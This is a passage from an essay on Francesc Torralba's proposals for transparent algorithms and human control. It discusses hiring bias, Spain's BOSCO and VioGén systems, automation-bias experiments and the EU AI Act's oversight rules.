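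Torralba's best answer is probably to divide the work. The system can predict how many years each patient would gain. The committee can decide whether those years should count for more than time already spent waiting, since that is a question of values that better predictions do not settle.

### Where a line could run

Cortina similarly sees an "abysmal" difference between using intelligent systems when making decisions and delegating to them decisions that are significant for people's lives and for nature. Matsumoto, for instance, could have governed with the android's advice or let the android govern. Cortina believes that intelligent systems can strengthen people's autonomy, but she wants a human being always to make the final decision and to give reasons for it when necessary.

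She retells a case that tests this rule. Schools in Washington, D.C. dismissed teachers who scored too low in an evaluation based half on pupils' results in reading and mathematics. One of them, Sarah Wysocki, was very popular with parents and her head teacher. Officials dismissed her, so in a sense human beings made the final decision. But when she asked how the consultancy behind the algorithm had arrived at her score, she got no answer. The dismissal breaks Cortina's rule only because the rule also requires giving reasons, since officials can easily meet the requirement of a human final decision by signing whatever the algorithm recommends.

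"Significant" is also a vague word. Choosing whom to hire is clearly significant and choosing tonight's series is not, but choosing what someone watches for a thousand evenings might be. Perfil's *Catrin Misselhorn* (2026) offers another test. Misselhorn, a German philosopher of machine ethics, thinks that machines may make moral decisions in some areas but not in others, and the headline quotes her as saying that people should use machines only to strengthen human self-determination. The nurse's meal planner passes this test and a feed that keeps her awake until two fails it, even though neither makes very significant decisions.

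Innerarity argues that algorithms are good at reaching goals that somebody has already set but of little help in setting them. His example is the system that assigns pupils to schools in New York, which can satisfy as many families' preferences as possible or produce a better social mix. There are good reasons for both, so people have to argue about which they want before the algorithm has anything to optimise. The same distinction applies to Correa's small choices. A driver chooses her destination and the navigation software finds the route, but a streaming service may rank series by how long they will keep people watching, which is a goal the viewers never chose.

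Arguably, language models now discuss goals quite well and might propose a compromise on school places that no councillor had thought of, which weakens the claim that algorithms are of little help with goals. But this does not affect Innerarity's main argument, which is about authority. He thinks democracies usually make better decisions than the alternatives, but that their legitimacy comes from the citizens' power to decide, whether they use it well or badly. A government of machines could therefore make wiser decisions than any parliament and still lack the right to rule, unless the people had authorised its goals and procedures.

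This argument would support Torralba's case about love more than his case about hiring. An app might one day predict happy marriages much better than the people who enter them. A woman who ignored it and married the wrong man would still have had every right to choose him, because it was her life. An employer cannot defend a hiring decision this way, because the life in question is the applicant's.

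## His proposals for transparent algorithms and human control

In his 2023 webinar, Torralba asked what criteria machines use to make decisions, and warned that these criteria can lead to discrimination. La Salle-URL's report does not explain how that happens, but Torralba, Núria Tria, Mar Rosàs and Guillem Martí do in a study of gender bias in hiring software. It appeared in *Lux Barcelona* (2022), the magazine of the Barcelona metropolitan area's transparency agency (Agencia de Transparencia del AMB), a month after his book. Because all four signed the study, it shows what Torralba was willing to endorse, but not which ideas were his.

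### How a biased criterion enters a system

An algorithm discriminates when it disadvantages people because of their sex, ethnicity, age or a similar trait, without a good reason. A screening system like the one that rejected Marta, the applicant with a three-year gap in her work history, could do this.

The designer must first choose a target, which is what the system will predict. The company wants good warehouse managers, but no database records how good a manager is, so she picks something the company did record, such as how long past managers stayed. If mothers left sooner because the shifts clashed with school hours, this target already disadvantages them.

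The system then learns from data. Some groups may barely appear in the records, and old records reflect the habits of the people who made them. The Agencia de Transparencia del AMB study describes how Amazon trained a recruiting system on ten years of staff records. About 85 per cent of the employees were men, and the system discarded women's applications. One passage in the study suggests that Amazon biased the system on purpose, while a later one blames unsupervised training on old records. The later explanation is more plausible and more troubling, because checking the designers' motives would not have revealed the fault.

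Someone also decides which traits count, how much weight each gets and where the cut-off lies. Deleting the applicant's sex from the data doesn't solve the problem, because career gaps and part-time jobs still reveal whether the applicant is a man or a woman. Torralba and his co-authors write that a system that scored work experience without allowing for this would be "at the same time objective and unjust", which is almost exactly Marta's case. An employer can also add a bias to a well-made system after buying it, for example by asking for ten years of unbroken experience.

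### What he asks for

Torralba demands to know who made an algorithm, how, and by what criteria. In the webinar report he doesn't say whether the developer, the buyer or the government must publish this, or what happens if they refuse. The Agencia de Transparencia del AMB study is more specific about hiring. It recommends that employers name the product, its manufacturer and the database that trained it, list the traits it actually scores, and publish anonymised results afterwards. The study prefers an ethical examination before anyone uses the system to strict sanctions as a first step, so an employer who doesn't disclose this information risks little.

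Torralba was more cautious by January 2025, when he spoke at IQS, a science and business school in Barcelona. According to Universitat Ramon Llull, he called transparency and explainability "essential, but not easy", because technical language turns AI into a "dark box" that people outside the field cannot judge.

He also wants "interdisciplinary and independent" ethics committees to check algorithms against the constitution and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. At IQS he added that the committees should include young people, old people and representatives of different cultures and religions, and admitted that this makes agreement harder. He does not say who would appoint the members, whether they could demand to see the code, or whether they could stop a company from using a system, even one they found to be discriminatory.

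The two documents also leave a committee with a lot to decide. Both forbid discrimination, but neither gives a way to measure it. HireVue and Pymetrics, two American hiring products discussed in the study, use the US four-fifths rule, which treats a result as suspect if one group's pass rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass, the ratio is 0.70 and the system fails. If 41 women pass, the ratio is 0.82 and the system is acceptable, though nine fewer women than men pass. The study criticises these products for applying the rule in Europe, where it has no legal basis. A European committee would need its own threshold, which the Universal Declaration does not provide.

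The webinar report mentions diversity and evaluation in programming only briefly. The study recommends that developers and personnel departments form mixed teams, with quotas where suitable, and hire experts on gender, since being a woman doesn't make someone an expert on it. It also recommends checking a system's results, especially its false negatives, the good candidates it rejected. Checking for false negatives is sensible but difficult, because an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The study recommends audits by independent agencies, but says little about who should fund them or what should follow a bad result.

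Torralba's last proposal, which he called the great challenge, is to form communities that bring together engineers and philosophers, mathematicians and humanists, physicists and theologians. At IQS he said that humanists don't understand how AI works technically and that technologists have difficulty identifying ethical dilemmas, and he suggested that they meet at universities. Universities can host such communities without anyone's permission, though they have no power over the companies. He is a little unfair to technologists. The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, whose 2018 paper is in the study's bibliography, showed that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of dark-skinned women far more often than that of light-skinned men.

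### The energy subsidy program

A dispute over a much simpler program has tested how much transparency is required. BOSCO, which Spain's energy ministry introduced in 2017, checks whether people qualify for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. The power company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a yes or no. The company has to follow that result, and rejected applicants usually aren't given reasons.

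Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for BOSCO's source code. The ministry refused, and two courts agreed with it, citing intellectual property and the security of personal data. Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) overruled them on 11 September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*. The judges held that a functional explanation of BOSCO was not enough, because only the code lets anyone check exactly whether the program follows the law. They accepted that disclosure carries some risk, but thought that outside scrutiny could also expose weaknesses early and that the state could require Civio to keep the code confidential.

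Torralba's question about criteria would not have helped Civio much, because the criteria for the discount were already public, in a royal decree and a ministerial order. BOSCO did not always apply them. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the foundation revealed in 2019 that errors in the program were keeping eligible people from receiving the discount. In court, Civio mentioned widows among those wrongly refused. It had found these errors without the code but needed the code to learn whether there were more, so how the programmers built the system mattered much more here than who they were.

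The state's lawyers argued that BOSCO was merely a tool within an administrative procedure. But the power companies must follow its answers, so the ministry has plainly delegated the decision to it rather than using it for advice. Spain's data protection agency took a similar view in 2024, when it classified BOSCO's answers as automated individual decisions.

The Tribunal Supremo judges also said that no independent authority checks such programs, so citizens depend on access to the code. Torralba's committees would provide this check. A committee could have spared Civio six years of litigation if it had the power to demand the code, but if it could only ask, it might have been refused as Civio was.

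Blázquez Ruiz (2022), in *La paradoja de la transparencia en la IA*, argues that transparency does not necessarily require revealing code, and that a reasonable explanation of the grounds for a decision can be enough. He is thinking of someone like a widow who loses her discount, who needs a reason she can understand and dispute and would find the code useless. The judges are thinking of an inspector, who needs the code because the ministry's explanation may be wrong.

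### Criteria that nobody wrote

BOSCO's programmers translated written rules into code, so an inspector can compare the two. A system that learned from hiring records contains no line of code for rejecting people who cared for a parent. Its code describes how it learns, and what it has learned is stored in numerical weights, sometimes billions of them. Even if a company published all the weights, Marta would still not know why the system rejected her.

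Disclosure can still show what the system predicts, what data it learned from, who set the cut-off and how often each group passes. If the company also lets an inspector use the system, she can run the paired-CV test that Marta's vendor skipped. She might find that a three-year gap lowers the score by 25 points without learning how the system arrived at that penalty. That finding may be enough for a discrimination complaint. A language model can add a fluent explanation, but she would still have to test it, since a plausible explanation may not describe what produced the score.

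Tests of this kind find only the biases that somebody thinks to look for. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, argues from experience in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that examining a system from outside is useful even for auditors who have its code, because some biases show only in their effects on people. Torralba's demand for evaluation is therefore more useful for learned systems than his demand to know the criteria.

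### How often police officers change a score

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk level, which determines how much protection she receives. In the version used until 2024, officers could raise the level but not lower it, according to Martínez, García and colleagues.

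Officers leave VioGén's score unchanged in about 95 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces this figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave the same figure ten years later to the New York Times, whose article also appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The Eticas auditors conclude that officers are delegating their agency to the system, and that it is unclear who is responsible for the level of protection a woman gets.

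The percentage alone does not prove them right, though they may be. An officer can think carefully about a case and agree with the score, and officers cannot lower a score they think is too high. The New York Times also examined a judicial review of 98 killings and found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. But if most women who report violence receive low scores, even a fairly good system will give low scores to many who are later killed. To judge the officers, researchers would need to know how often they raised a score when they had good reason to.

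Transparency could help here and would take few resources. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* found that only 35 per cent of women knew their own risk score. A woman who learns that the police consider her at low risk can tell them, for example, that her husband has just bought a gun.

The 95 per cent figure describes the old system. VioGén-2 replaced it in October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect in July 2025, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics* (2025).

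### Experiments with a mistaken machine

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues studied human supervision of AI by deliberately giving people wrong advice. In two experiments, participants judged whether defendants were guilty of various crimes, with support from what they believed was an AI system. Some saw its answer before making their own judgement and others only afterwards. Wrong answers made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw the answer first.

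This suggests that officers using VioGén should record their own estimate before they see the score. But people who have already committed to an estimate may ignore good advice as well as bad.

A 2025 experiment is closer to Marta's case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants, with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose applicants from different racial groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Nobody's job depended on the results, and a recruiter who has to work with the person she picks may be more careful. Still, these participants often followed the recommendation even though they could easily have ignored it.

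People may defer to machines partly because they no longer trust themselves. In *El algoritmo paternalista*, Agudo Díaz and Liberal (2024) link delegation to algorithms to decades of research that has made people doubt human judgement, and to a much older hope that machines will relieve them of unwanted work. If so, telling supervisors to be more critical will achieve little unless they also have reason to trust their own judgement.

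### The supervisor who takes the blame

Suppose VioGén rates a woman as low risk, an officer with nine other cases that afternoon signs the form, and her husband attacks her. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the officer's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because he takes the blame for a system over which he had little control. Requiring a human supervisor can therefore do more to shield the ministry from blame than to keep the woman safe.

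This is a serious objection to Torralba, because he insists that a person must be responsible and the signature seems to supply one. But he can answer it from his own premises. In the Agencia de Transparencia del AMB study, he and his co-authors assume that human beings can be responsible because they are capable of free acts, which they intend and carry out by their own will. An officer with five minutes per case meets this condition no better than a manager with ten minutes for four hundred applications. The officer's signature therefore does not close the responsibility gap, and here too his superiors share the blame.

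The study raises the question of whether it is enough for a person to validate an AI's suggestions, but does not specify how much intervention would be enough. It calls for supervision to continue for as long as the system is in use, with employers and workers' representatives taking part so that the vendor does not supervise itself. It also acknowledges that no single person could be responsible for all of this.

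Any fuller answer has to be a reconstruction of Torralba's view. The officer would need time to talk to the woman, information beyond the questionnaire, and the authority to raise or lower the level. He would have to give his reasons, and his superiors could not punish him for reasonably disagreeing with the score. They could test this arrangement by giving officers practice files with known errors and counting how many they correct. If officers correct almost none, the ministry has delegated the decision to the algorithm, regardless of what is written on the form.

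If VioGén predicted attacks much better than officers did, having officers change more of its scores could leave more women unprotected. As with the kidney committee, people would then do better to leave the prediction to the system and decide what level of risk warrants a patrol car outside a woman's home. They would also have to stop using the system if its predictions got worse.

### The European duty of human oversight

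The EU's AI Act turns part of this into law. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

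This is much more precise than the reports of Torralba's lectures and, unlike his committees, it is backed by fines. But the Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a case and no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. It also lets the providers of most hiring systems assess their own compliance, so no independent committee has to approve the software that rejects Marta.

The Act does not clearly cover the two Spanish systems either. Its high-risk list includes software that decides on public benefits and software the police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. However, its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, which probably leaves out BOSCO. VioGén is harder to classify, since Martínez and colleagues describe it as a product of classical statistics rather than AI.

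The duties for hiring systems were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Until then, someone like Marta has to rely on equality law and on Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Because of the word "solely", an employer has a reason to add a person who clicks "accept", so as to avoid the restriction. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to grant a loan.
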